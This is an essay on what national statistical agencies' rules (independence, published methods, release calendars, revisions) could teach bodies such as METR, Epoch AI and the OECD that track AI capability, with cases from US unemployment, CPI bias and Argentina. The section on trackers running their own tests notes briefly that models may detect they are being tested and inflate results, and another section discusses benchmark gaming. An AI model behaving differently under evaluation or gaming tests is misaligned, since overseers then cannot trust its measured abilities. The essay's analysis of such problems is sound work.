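# What official statistics agencies can teach the measurement of AI capability

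## What are official statistics, and who measures AI capability today?

Official statistics are numbers that public bodies compile under professional rules for the government and the public, such as how many people live in a country, how fast prices are rising, and how many people want work but cannot find it. Public bodies whose main job is to produce these numbers are called statistical agencies, and most countries have at least one, usually a national statistical office. Much of what they publish is in series, which are repeated measurements of the same quantity that readers can compare over time. Voters judge governments by these figures, and unions and employers use them in bargaining, so many of the agencies' rules are meant to help political opponents accept the same number.

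AI capability now has its own statistical series, produced under far fewer rules than official statistics. Non-profits, companies and a few public institutes test models on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish how the scores change as new models come out. A capability tracker is any body that publishes repeated measurements of what AI models can do. Legislators, investors and journalists quote trackers' numbers much as they quote growth or inflation.

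### One number from collection to release

The US unemployment rate is a good example of an official statistic. The Census Bureau collects the survey answers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the result. *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, a BLS explainer for the general public, begins with why the agency does not use two possible sources. Records of unemployment benefits would be cheap, but they miss people who are still jobless when their benefits run out and the many others who never qualify or apply. Asking every household in the country each month would cost too much and take too long.

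The U.S. government has surveyed households every month since 1940. The Census Bureau groups the country's counties and independent cities into about 2,000 areas, selects about 800 of them, and draws a sample of about 60,000 eligible households, with about 110,000 people. Each household answers for four months, drops out for eight, and returns for four more, so about three-quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next. The survey is designed this way because change is easier to measure when most of the respondents stay the same.

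Interviewers visit or telephone and ask about a single week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. They never ask whether anyone is unemployed, and neither the interviewer nor the respondent picks the category. The interviewer reads out fixed questions (did you do any work for pay or profit last week, what have you done to find work in the last four weeks, could you have started a job) and a computer program applies the definitions to the answers. A person without a job counts as unemployed after at least one active attempt to find work in those four weeks, provided that they could have started. Reading job advertisements does not qualify; answering one does. A student who applies in April for a job that she cannot start until June is outside the labour force altogether. Workers waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed whether they search or not. The rate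 is then:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

People outside the labour force are in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the unemployment rate, so the rate falls when a jobless person gives up looking for work. The Bureau therefore estimates the number of these "discouraged workers" separately.

Statisticians weight the answers so that the sample matches the population by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and state. The Bureau estimates that, nine times out of ten, its monthly estimate of unemployed people falls within about 300,000 of what a full count would give. That is a little under 0.2 percentage points in a labour force of roughly 170 million, so a rise of 0.1 points in the unemployment rate in a single month may be only sampling error. The Bureau publishes the rate early the next month, on a date it announced long before.

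Nearly all of these choices could have been different. A job search threshold of two weeks or eight would also be defensible, and each would give a different unemployment rate. The published rate is still useful because its definition is public and the same every month, and the politicians whose records depend on the rate do not choose the definition.

### The ten principles and where they came from

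States do not always produce their numbers this way, and for decades half of Europe did not. *50 Years of the Conference of European Statisticians* (Malaguerra, Bodin and colleagues, 2003) describes statisticians in the centrally planned economies whose main duty was to check that results matched the planners' requirements. When the communist governments fell in 1989, those statisticians had technical skill but lacked the public's trust, just as many more people needed sound figures to make decisions that planners used to make. In Western offices, too, pressure sometimes affected the integrity of statistics between 1945 and 1965. The American Statistical Association issued a professional code in 1979 and the International Statistical Institute issued one in 1985, but these codes covered statisticians of every kind and did not address the position of a publicly funded office that has a duty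 to provide its numbers to everyone.

In June 1990 the Polish delegation brought a rough draft of a "Statistical Convention" to the Conference of European Statisticians, which works under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. The Conference set up a working group led by Poland. It wanted a text as high as possible in the hierarchy of instruments, though "without necessarily being a legally binding instrument". At a seminar in Budapest the following March, the drafters decided to set out values instead of techniques, in the form of ten commandments. The Conference adopted the result in 1991, and the Economic Commission for Europe did so on 15 April 1992. The UN then asked countries in its other regions for their views. Of the 61 that replied, all but two agreed with the ten principles. In April 1994 the Statistical Commission, the UN's forum for national statisticians, adopted the principles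 for the whole world, changing only the preamble to remove its references to Europe.

The General Assembly took another twenty years to endorse the principles. According to *Principles of official statistics*, a short history from BHAS, the statistical agency of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Hungary introduced the draft with 48 co-sponsors. The Assembly passed it on 29 January 2014 as resolution 68/261, *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The wording of the ten principles has not changed since 1992. The word "independence" does not appear in them or in the 1992 preamble, but the 2014 preamble calls the "professional independence and accountability" of statistical agencies crucial. Professional independence here means the power of statisticians to choose the methods, content and timing of their releases without political or commercial direction.

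Under Principle 1, agencies are to compile statistics that "meet the test of practical utility" and make them available impartially, because citizens have a right to public information. Bodin (2023), in *History of the FPOS*, reads the utility test as a limit on statisticians, who may not collect something merely because they think it would be useful; society decides what it needs. To keep releases impartial, the UN Statistical Commission's implementation guidelines, *United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2015), advise agencies to announce release dates and times beforehand, give all users the figures at the same moment, and make any exception public. These practices help prevent ministers from seeing a bad number early and preparing an answer, or from moving its release to a more convenient date.

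Many countries fell short of this. The UN's statisticians surveyed 194 national offices for *Implementation of the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2003), and 112 replied. About a third of those had no advance calendar of releases. A fifth needed political approval before publishing in specific cases, such as figures on consumer prices, gross domestic product and poverty. Yet 95 percent said they drew up their work plans free from political interference. The offices were assessing themselves, and fewer than a third of the least developed countries replied, so the actual situation was probably worse.

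Under principle 2, agencies decide on methods "according to strictly professional considerations". The UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* (2025) applies this to the head of the national office, who should be appointed on competence alone and have sole responsibility for methods and the timing of releases. In the unemployment example, statisticians, not the labour minister, decide how long the job-search window is.

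Principle 3 requires agencies to present their sources, methods and procedures. Much of this information is metadata, which is structured information on how an agency defined, collected, computed and revised a number. The UN Statistics Division wants metadata to be good enough for users to judge whether the data fit their purpose. Metadata also protects the agency, because an economist who suspects a flaw can look for it rather than just allege it.

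Principle 4 entitles agencies to comment when others misread or misuse statistics, which Bodin describes as a kind of administrative immunity for the statistician who speaks up. Offices have found this difficult to put into practice. In the 2003 survey, only 37 percent reported fully implementing the principle, and 7 percent had not implemented it at all, the highest share for any principle. The UN Statistical Commission also warns that an office that enters a public argument can look defensive or partisan. Some national laws have gone further. New Zealand's Statistics Act of 1975, since replaced, also let the chief statistician comment on the validity of *unofficial* statistics, which would include a private AI series.

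Principle 6, on confidentiality, requires agencies to keep data about individual people and firms secret and to use it only for statistics. The UN Statistics Division rules out any use in investigations, surveillance or court cases. This was the best-observed principle in 2003, with 80 percent of offices reporting full implementation. Agencies have a practical reason to follow it, because few people would tell an interviewer about their odd jobs if the answer might reach the tax office. Protecting firms' data matters for AI because developers hold much of the information that an outside measurer would want.

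Principle 9 promotes international concepts, classifications and methods. The Cold War had shown European statisticians why these were needed. Western countries measured their economies by gross domestic product, while the planned economies used an accounting system built around net material product, which left out most services. Even when a Western country and a planned economy both published careful figures, there could be no common basis for saying which was richer. Malaguerra and colleagues recount years of work on links between the two systems, and as late as 1989 the prevailing view at the Conference was that both would continue.

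The remaining four principles are more procedural. Agencies may use surveys, administrative records or any other source, weighing quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents (principle 5). The laws and rules of the statistical system must be public (7), agencies within a country should coordinate (8), and countries should help one another (10).

### How a non-binding text acquires force

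A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation that no court will enforce, so the principles need national law to make them binding. The UN Statistics Division advises countries to put them into a fairly general statistics act and leave the details to regulations and guidelines, partly because politicians get a chance to interfere each time the act is reopened. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has a model act, the *Generic Law on Official Statistics*, that governments can adapt, and ECLAC, the UN's commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, has published a version for its own region. The European Union wrote the principles into a regulation in 1997. Other international organizations also apply some pressure. The International Monetary Fund drew on the principles for its data standards, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, measured the statistics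 of applicants such as Poland and Korea against them.

Governments have been careful to keep the UN itself out of enforcing the principles of official statistics. The Secretary-General proposed an "independent advisory board" on the principles in the United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, a report for the Statistical Commission's 2024 session. When the Commission settled the board's terms a year later, members renamed it the Consultative Advisory Board, stressed its "advisory and non-prescriptive nature", and replaced the phrase "addressing instances of non-adherence" with "providing guidance to strengthen adherence" (UN Statistical Commission, *Report on the fifty-sixth session*, 2025). A government that pressures its statisticians can expect bad publicity, perhaps difficult questions from a lender, and whatever action its own courts take.

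### The bodies that track AI

METR, a research non-profit in California, publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test them all. METR has no release calendar, and its policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind.

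Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many AI benchmarks into one number. It draws on 41 benchmarks so that models can still be compared once the best ones score near the maximum on any single test. Artificial Analysis, a private company, also publishes a capability index, the Intelligence Index, along with comparisons of models' price and speed.

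Two of the trackers are public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests leading models, sometimes before release, and focuses mostly on dangerous abilities such as hacking. The OECD has published indicators that rate AI against scales of human ability. The OECD compiles official statistics in many other fields, but no statistics act governs either body's measurement of AI.

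AI companies also measure their own models and announce benchmark scores at launch. They choose the tests, run them, and decide which results to publish.

Organizations that track AI capability could copy three practices from statistical agencies: professional independence, methods documented well enough for an outsider to check the numbers, and planned revisions. A revision changes a published number because of new data, a new method or a corrected error. The UN Statistical Commission advises agencies to publish their revision policy, give notice of changes in method, and correct mistakes openly and quickly. Each practice costs money and limits the freedom of whoever adopts it. The trackers could adopt the practices themselves, a public body could start its own official series, or an outside authority could certify series that others produce.

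## Is AI capability enough like prices or employment for the comparison to hold?

Copying the methods of statistical agencies makes sense only if AI capability resembles the things those agencies measure. The OECD has worked on that assumption for years. Staneva, in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, describes a project that aims to give policymakers and the public measures of AI comparable to economic growth, inflation or the unemployment rate. These measures would give non-experts a high-level picture of a complicated development and help governments decide whether to intervene.

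Few would object to that aim. But a number can serve the same purpose as the unemployment rate without being the same kind of number. The argument that the agencies' rules would also work for AI has four premises:

1. People who disagree about AI can agree on what capability means before anyone measures it.
2. The companies whose models are under test cannot easily bend the result.
3. The number keeps its meaning after people begin to rely on it.
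4. Equal steps on the scale stand for equal gains in ability.

Prices and jobs do not meet these conditions perfectly either, so the question is how much worse AI does.

### The OECD's indicators

Staneva's project aimed to produce five to ten measures, each with a few levels described in words, and to repeat them at regular intervals with standard instruments. The OECD released the result in June 2025 as *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. It has nine five-level scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, such as the retrieval behind a search engine, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists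 and assessment specialists built the scales over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The experts used formal tests where they existed, but relied on judgement for social interaction and creativity because there were hardly any tests for them.

The OECD put AI at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for the other five abilities, as of November 2024, but acknowledged that many researchers might disagree. Each rating is based on the best system of any type, so AI was rated 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess, while typical language models would have been rated 2. The OECD also gives two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In the overview chapter, a system must reliably have most aspects of the ability described at that level, and in the methods chapter, it must be able to simulate all of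 them. The difference would matter to a labour statistician, because a system with most of the abilities at level 3 is rated 3 under the first version and 2 under the second.

The OECD made regular repetition one of its own criteria and planned the first update of its indicators for the beginning of 2026, a plan its team repeated in *From PISA to AI*, a blog post from June 2025. The update seems not to have appeared. In its 2025 report, the OECD had deferred the first full version until it had gathered feedback and developed an updating protocol, and in June 2026 the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed no new ratings. The OECD had nevertheless used the indicators that May to build a measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI. Anyone who consults the indicators in late 2026 is therefore probably reading a judgement about GPT-4o and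 its contemporaries. Unemployment figures published two years late would have few readers.

### Agreeing on what to count

Labour statisticians agreed on a definition of unemployment before they compared it across countries. UNCTAD's *Unemployment* gives the international definition of the unemployed as people of working age who had no work during the reference period, were available for work, and had taken specific steps to find it within a specified recent period. It is based on the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013), which replaced one from 1982. Anyone who does at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the reference week counts as employed. Employment takes priority over unemployment, so everyone of working age falls into exactly one group: employed, unemployed or outside the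 labour force.

Countries still define unemployment slightly differently. Someone who has arranged to start a job next month and has stopped looking counts as unemployed under the international definition but as outside the labour force under the American rule, which requires an active search. Economists can allow for the difference because both rules are public.

Consumer prices also began with a concept. In the Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a panel that the US Senate Finance Committee had appointed explained how the consumer price index works. Statisticians survey households to find out what they buy, fix a representative basket, and follow its cost:

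index = 100 × sum over all items of (share of base-period spending × price now ÷ price in base period)

The concept is simple, but economists long disagreed about what a homeowner's housing costs. Until the 1980s the Bureau of Labor Statistics added up house prices, mortgage interest, property taxes, insurance and maintenance; then it switched to the rent the home would fetch. The Treasury later estimated that the older treatment had pushed the index used for Social Security 6.5 percent too high by 1982, and that the overpaid benefits, with interest, had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996. Congress and the Bureau also had different ideas of what the index was for. Congress had tied benefits to it to protect people against the rising cost of living, although the Bureau had been explaining for years that it was not a cost-of-living index.

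AI has no counterpart to the 2013 resolution. METR's time horizons, the OECD's scales and Epoch AI's capability index each rest on a different idea of capability. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index gains breadth by giving up a unit that an outsider can interpret. Pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text in its first phase of training, is another possible measure. These measures could move differently in the same month without any of them being wrong.

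The OECD learned how much the missing concept matters in 2021, when it asked computer scientists whether AI could pass its numeracy test for adults and their ratings diverged sharply. According to Staneva, some had pictured a single system that had to read tables, process images and interpret graphs, and others a separate narrow system for each type of question. The OECD rewrote the instructions and asked four specialists to try again the following year.

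Experts who advised the OECD raised a harder objection, which better instructions cannot remove. Tests for people assume that related abilities occur together, so a pupil who gets a sample of arithmetic questions right can probably do the rest. A machine may score well on one task without any underlying ability that would help it with others. If so, "capability" may not be a single quantity.

The best reply is that unemployment is also a convention. Statisticians chose the threshold of one hour of work a week, partly so that the figures would cover part-time and casual work, and later conferences can change it. AI researchers could also choose a definition, provided that it was narrow. An optimist and a sceptic can agree on "the length of software task that a model completes half the time" and still disagree about what it implies for jobs. The statisticians' practice of defining the quantity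 first therefore carries over to AI, but the single headline number for "AI capability" probably does not. School testing may be a closer comparison than prices, since a reading score also stands for something that nobody can observe directly. The OECD has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years in its PISA programme, and the team behind the indicators hopes to develop "a PISA for AI".

### How much bias a mature series can carry

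It would be unfair to hold AI measurement to a standard that inflation measurement has never met. A fixed basket of goods gets less representative as people change what they buy. Suppose a household spends half its meat budget on beef and half on chicken, and the price of beef doubles. The meat index rises by 50 percent, although the household can switch to chicken and eat about as well without spending that much more. The Boskin Commission called this substitution bias. It described three other sources of bias: shoppers moving to cheaper stores, existing products getting better, and new products entering the basket late or never.

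Improvement in quality is the hardest of these to handle. If a refrigerator costs 10 percent more and uses less electricity, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much is payment for a better refrigerator, because shops don't record the split. Adding up all the sources of bias, the Commission estimated that the index would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The government used the index to adjust nearly a third of its spending, and the Congressional Budget Office calculated that a bias of this size would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

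An essay in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought the Bureau might be overestimating gains in quality by as much as the Commission thought it was underestimating them, so economists disagreed even about the direction of the quality bias. The Bureau kept improving the index, making seven changes of method between December 1996 and June 1999, according to *Consumer Price Index* (2000), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. About two decades after the Commission, Brent Moulton, a veteran of the US statistical agencies, still put the overstatement of inflation at about 0.85 percentage points a year, according to Brookings' *Measuring inflation*.

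So pensions and wage contracts can be based on a series that is wrong by a known amount, even when the direction of the error in one component is disputed. It helped that the Bureau published its method, because outsiders could then challenge particular steps and estimate the error they caused. AI trackers can aim for the same without first solving every measurement problem.

The comparison with prices is weaker in one respect, because price statisticians try to remove quality change from their figures, whereas AI trackers want to measure it. An AI benchmark is a fixed basket of tasks, and it has little left to measure once models can do nearly all of them. In 1996 the American price basket was replaced about once a decade. AI benchmarks become outdated much faster, and trackers have to link each new one to the old to continue a series.

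### A few respondents with a stake in the answer

The American unemployment survey draws on about 60,000 households. Few of them have much to gain from the published rate, and a false answer from one would not visibly change it. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and one new model from any of them can set the latest point on a tracker's chart. These companies know that the tests are coming, and they have a lot at stake in the results. Nguyen and Fithian note that the press has compared METR's chart with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and presume the chart has convinced many people of AI's future investment returns.

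A respondent with a stake in the result is less of a problem if nobody has to take its word. Price collectors read the price tags instead of asking a shop whether it has raised its prices. A tracker can likewise run a released model on tasks the tracker has chosen. METR does this, giving the model the same instructions as the human engineers and scoring the attempts automatically. The unemployment interview similarly never asks whether anyone is unemployed. AI companies that announce scores for their own models are more like a household that reports its own unemployment category.

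A tracker that runs its own tests still faces difficulties. A model may be able to detect from the form of a task that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report, cited in Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), concludes that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, either because models produce inflated results or because the test setting differs too much from actual use. A tracker also cannot test a model that its developer has not made available.

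Random sampling is little help with so few companies. A labour survey can make up for missing households by reweighting the rest, but reweighting can't make up for a missing developer that has the best model. Trackers would need something closer to a census of leading developers. Many countries legally require businesses to answer official surveys, but private trackers such as METR and Epoch AI can't compel developers to answer.

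### Tests that become targets

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in his work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, which people usually shorten to "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure."

An AI benchmark score on 200 tasks is informative about the thousands of tasks outside the set as long as nobody has prepared the model for those 200. If the developer trains the model on them, or on close imitations, its score rises more than its ability on the other tasks. Readers who learned from earlier models what a given score meant will then overrate the new one. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone, since engineers naturally work on whatever their managers look at. *From PISA to AI* quotes Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, who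 dismissed many capability claims as "benchmark hacking", and the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described "an evaluation crisis". Both are insiders' opinions, and they don't establish how large the effect is.

Official statistics face the same pressure. A government that wanted a lower unemployment rate could enrol jobless people in training courses and stop counting them. The international definition prevents this by counting people in retraining schemes within employment programmes as unemployed, according to UNCTAD. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians also decided not to count people as employed if they must work to receive a state benefit. Statisticians looked for easy ways to improve the rate and wrote the definition to rule them out.

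Trackers can do likewise, and they can also keep the tasks secret, much as agencies keep the identity of sampled households secret. But testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the tasks to those servers. Secret tasks also make the method harder for outsiders to check, and the agencies' documentation rules are supposed to allow such checks. Still, pressure on a measure is a reason for more statistical discipline. If companies train towards the published number, people whom the companies do not direct should choose the tasks and retire the worn-out ones.

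### Unequal steps on the scale

Whether prices rise from 100 to 110 or from 200 to 220, the same basket costs 10 percent more. On METR's chart, a tenfold rise in the time horizon likewise looks like the same advance wherever on the scale it starts. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this reading on METR's public data, which cover 228 software tasks and 26 models.

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR timed software engineers, typically with about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful ones. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure. It then ran the models and fitted a curve to their successes. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian take as their starting point, the curve is:

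ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The formula assumes that every doubling adds the same difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four.

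Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve that is the same for all models and never slopes downwards. In a fuller version, they also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for correlation between repeated runs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length.

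To check that they had not fitted noise, they held back a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the outcomes on those tasks. Both their versions beat the original on all twelve scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For individual models, the margins of error were mostly too wide to show a difference, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide.

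METR's series holds up better than the headline finding suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and they call human time a strong predictor of difficulty on the task suite as a whole. *BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis of METR's tasks, similarly reports that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explains 81 percent of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of the models' abilities without converting them into minutes, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's line tracks something real about the models, but labeling it in human minutes is misleading over the range where difficulty stays flat as human time increases.

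Outside software, the time a task takes people is a less dependable unit. METR itself found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of models that operate a computer through its screen, 76 percent of the tasks that take people over two hours were hard for the models, but so were 44 percent of those that take people under half an hour. Tasks that people do quickly can still require perception and interaction skills that models lack. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) sensibly concludes from a set of mathematical programming puzzles that horizons are summaries specific to one AI benchmark, and depend on its tasks and on the humans chosen for comparison.

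The curve also doesn't show why models fail more often on longer tasks. The risk of a fatal mistake might be constant for every minute of work, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, or it might fall as the work goes on, as later fits suggested. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes an argument, long familiar to demographers, that data on many different tasks cannot show which is right. If each task had its own constant risk, the safer tasks would account for most of the successes at long durations, so the average risk would appear to fall even though no single task's risk did. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task, and until someone has done that, extrapolating to longer work is risky.

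Agencies also work with uneven units. A person who works one hour a week and a person who works forty each add one to the count of the employed. Statisticians therefore measure hours worked as well, to show whether a rise in employment comes from full-time jobs or from jobs of a few hours a week. Nguyen and Fithian similarly recommend publishing time horizons with a plot of how human time converts into difficulty. Readers could then see that a rise from 4 to 15 minutes means little and a rise from one hour to four means a lot. For tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's suite ends, nobody yet knows whether the curve is flat or steep, so a doubling there has no settled meaning.

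## How is a statistical agency kept independent, and what happens when it is not?

Whoever decides what counts as a job search, or when to retire an outdated test, needs protection from everyone with a stake in the answer. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) legally requires professional independence in every member state.

A legal principle of independence won't stop a finance minister who wants a more favorable figure from replacing the chief statistician, ordering a change of method, or interfering with how and when the figure is published. Most of the rules that protect agencies exist to block one of these moves.

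### The chief statistician

The easiest way for a government to change a statistic is to replace the official responsible for it. In 2015 the EU added an article on the heads of national statistical offices to its statistics regulation. The article makes two UN recommendations legally binding, that heads be appointed for their competence and that they have sole control of methods and releases. It also lets heads manage their offices and forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government or other body. Member states may not dismiss or transfer them for reasons that compromise professional independence.

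The article does not list acceptable reasons. The European Statistical System's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2017), which the statistical offices adopted for themselves, goes a little further and says that national law should specify the grounds for ending a head's time in office. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024), which amended the EU law again, says that governments should justify an early dismissal well and explain it. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

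Neither European text requires a fixed term. A term that runs past the next election protects a chief statistician only if the law also restricts removal, and in the United States it does not. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term by statute "unless sooner removed". The statute does not limit the grounds for removal, so a president can dismiss the commissioner over a bad jobs report.

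Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created a board, now known as the UK Statistics Authority, that answers to Parliament instead of a minister. Its statutory objective is to promote and safeguard official statistics that "serve the public good". Its chief executive under the Act was the National Statistician, who also ran the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

### Data and methods

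An agency with an independent head still needs data. Under the European code, agencies should have the legal power to compel answers to their surveys. The 2024 amendment also lets national offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, request data that private companies hold. The data must be strictly necessary, and companies must supply them free of charge, although small firms are mostly exempt. If a company ignores a formal demand from Eurostat, the European Commission can fine it up to €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat within three years, which is a very small sum for a large technology company.

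An agency's control over its methods comes under pressure when money depends on the result. The British act contains an exception for the retail prices index (RPI), an old measure of inflation that determines payments on many government bonds. Its formula tends to produce higher inflation than the newer indices, and the ONS has long discouraged people from using it. Before changing the index, the Authority must ask the Bank of England whether the change would be fundamental and materially harm the holders of certain bonds. If the Bank says yes, the Authority needs the consent of the Chancellor, the finance minister. In 2019 the Authority proposed bringing the RPI into line with a better index. Successive chancellors refused to allow this before 2030, when the last of those bonds matures, so British statisticians have to keep publishing an index they consider defective.

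American statistical agencies sit inside government departments, so their rules are mainly about the parent department. In 2014 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued Directive 1, which set out four basic responsibilities: relevance and timeliness, accuracy, objectivity, and confidentiality. Ten years later OMB turned them into a binding regulation, usually called the trust regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) describes how it works for the 16 agencies and units it covers. Parent departments must let them determine their own methods and ways of publishing, and departmental staff generally may not comment on figures before release. The departments' inspectors general, their internal auditors, check compliance at least every three years.

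The trust regulation took effect on 10 December 2024 and is still in force. Departments have until December 2026 to revise rules that obstruct their statisticians, and the inspectors' first reviews are due on or after 10 December. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* describes an event where Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, said that nobody had tried to withdraw the regulation in its first year and that the biggest risk was that departments would do nothing. If an inspector finds a breach, the chief statistician, an official in OMB, is supposed to work with the department to fix it. This is a weak deterrent when the department's own secretary or the White House wants the breach.

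### The hour of release

A government that cannot change a figure may still try to control how people hear about it. In 1971, the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it publicly characterized some newly released unemployment figures (Office of Management and Budget [OMB], 2008). Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and OMB issued Directive 3, which governs the release of major economic indicators. The directive now covers 36 series, including employment and consumer prices, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Directive 4, from 2008, covers the release of other statistical products, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025).

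The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) contains most of the current rules. The last report of each year must give the date and time of every report in the following year. An agency may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why. For monthly and quarterly series, it must announce a change of method at least three reports ahead, which gives users of monthly figures about three months to object or adjust their models. If its preliminary figures keep missing in the same direction, it must correct the bias. Every three years, it must evaluate each series, including the size and direction of all revisions.

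Agencies should publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe. A short gap keeps the figures useful and leaves less time for leaks. The president receives them through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers as soon as they are ready. The head of the agency may give others early access, but only under strict security conditions. People who get figures under embargo, such as journalists, may see them at most 30 minutes before release.

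Officials outside the agency must then wait before commenting, so that the public sees the number before the government's account of it. The wait was originally an hour. Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) reports that Air Force One sometimes left late so that President Obama could comment on good jobs numbers without breaking the rule. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) cut the wait to 30 minutes, citing changes in communication technology. A committee of the American Economic Association had objected that OMB's proposal included too little discussion of the trade-offs to show that 30 minutes would still be enough.

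Directive 3 restrains the White House, but the White House itself issued it. An official in OMB can grant exceptions to most of it, and it sets no penalties. On 1 June 2018 President Trump, who had already seen that morning's employment report, posted 69 minutes before its release that he was looking forward to the numbers. Traders correctly took this as a sign that the numbers were good, but nobody was in a position to discipline him.

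British ministers had longer early access. The 2007 act excluded it from the Authority's code of practice and let ministers set the rules, and in 2008 they allowed up to 24 hours. In 2017 the National Statistician, John Pullinger, ended ministers' early access to ONS figures anyway. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone!*, used the change as a natural experiment. Before it, prices in British financial markets had tended to move in the direction a figure implied shortly before its release, as if some traders already knew it. The drift disappeared once early access ended. The comparison can't identify who leaked the figures, but it is unusually direct evidence that a rule limiting early access has an effect.

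### Argentina: a false index with real prices next door

In early 2007 Argentina's government wanted lower inflation figures than its statistical office, INDEC, was producing. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, had demanded the names of the shops where INDEC collected prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, refused because the law made them confidential. The government removed her, and for most of the next eight years INDEC reported inflation of around 10 percent a year while private economists estimated about 25. The low figures saved the government money, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index.

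The 1968 law that founded INDEC placed it within the executive branch and did not stop ministers from replacing its managers. Staff protests and press coverage did not stop them either. In 2011 the government fined private consultancies for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom the commerce secretary could not fine, then began announcing an average of the consultancies' figures every month.

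In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo compared official inflation with supermarket prices in five Latin American countries. Between October 2007 and March 2011 he collected daily prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each country and built an index from them using the official weights. His index came close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it rose at nearly three times the official rate. The results from the other four countries make the Argentine finding convincing, because they show that supermarket websites are a reasonable guide to inflation when nobody is interfering with the official figures. Cavallo could make this comparison because prices are public and he could collect them himself, which an outsider could not do with a household survey.

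The International Monetary Fund requires its members to supply accurate data. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina, which had been publishing false figures for six years. It had never before censured a country over its statistics. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the consumer price index, and started a new one in 2016. The Fund lifted the censure that November.

The latest dispute is about when INDEC should adopt a new price index. The agency had the index ready and planned to use it from the January 2026 figures. Its basket was based on a household spending survey from 2017–18 and would have replaced one from 2004–05. Marco Lavagna, INDEC's head, resigned days before the figures were due, and INDEC kept using the old basket. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said that he and President Milei had wanted to wait until inflation was firmly on its way down. Nobody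 has shown that INDEC falsified prices, and an outdated basket is much less serious than invented data. But a minister still decided when a new method would start, and he based the decision on the path of inflation, which the index measures. Under the European rules, the statistician would make that decision.

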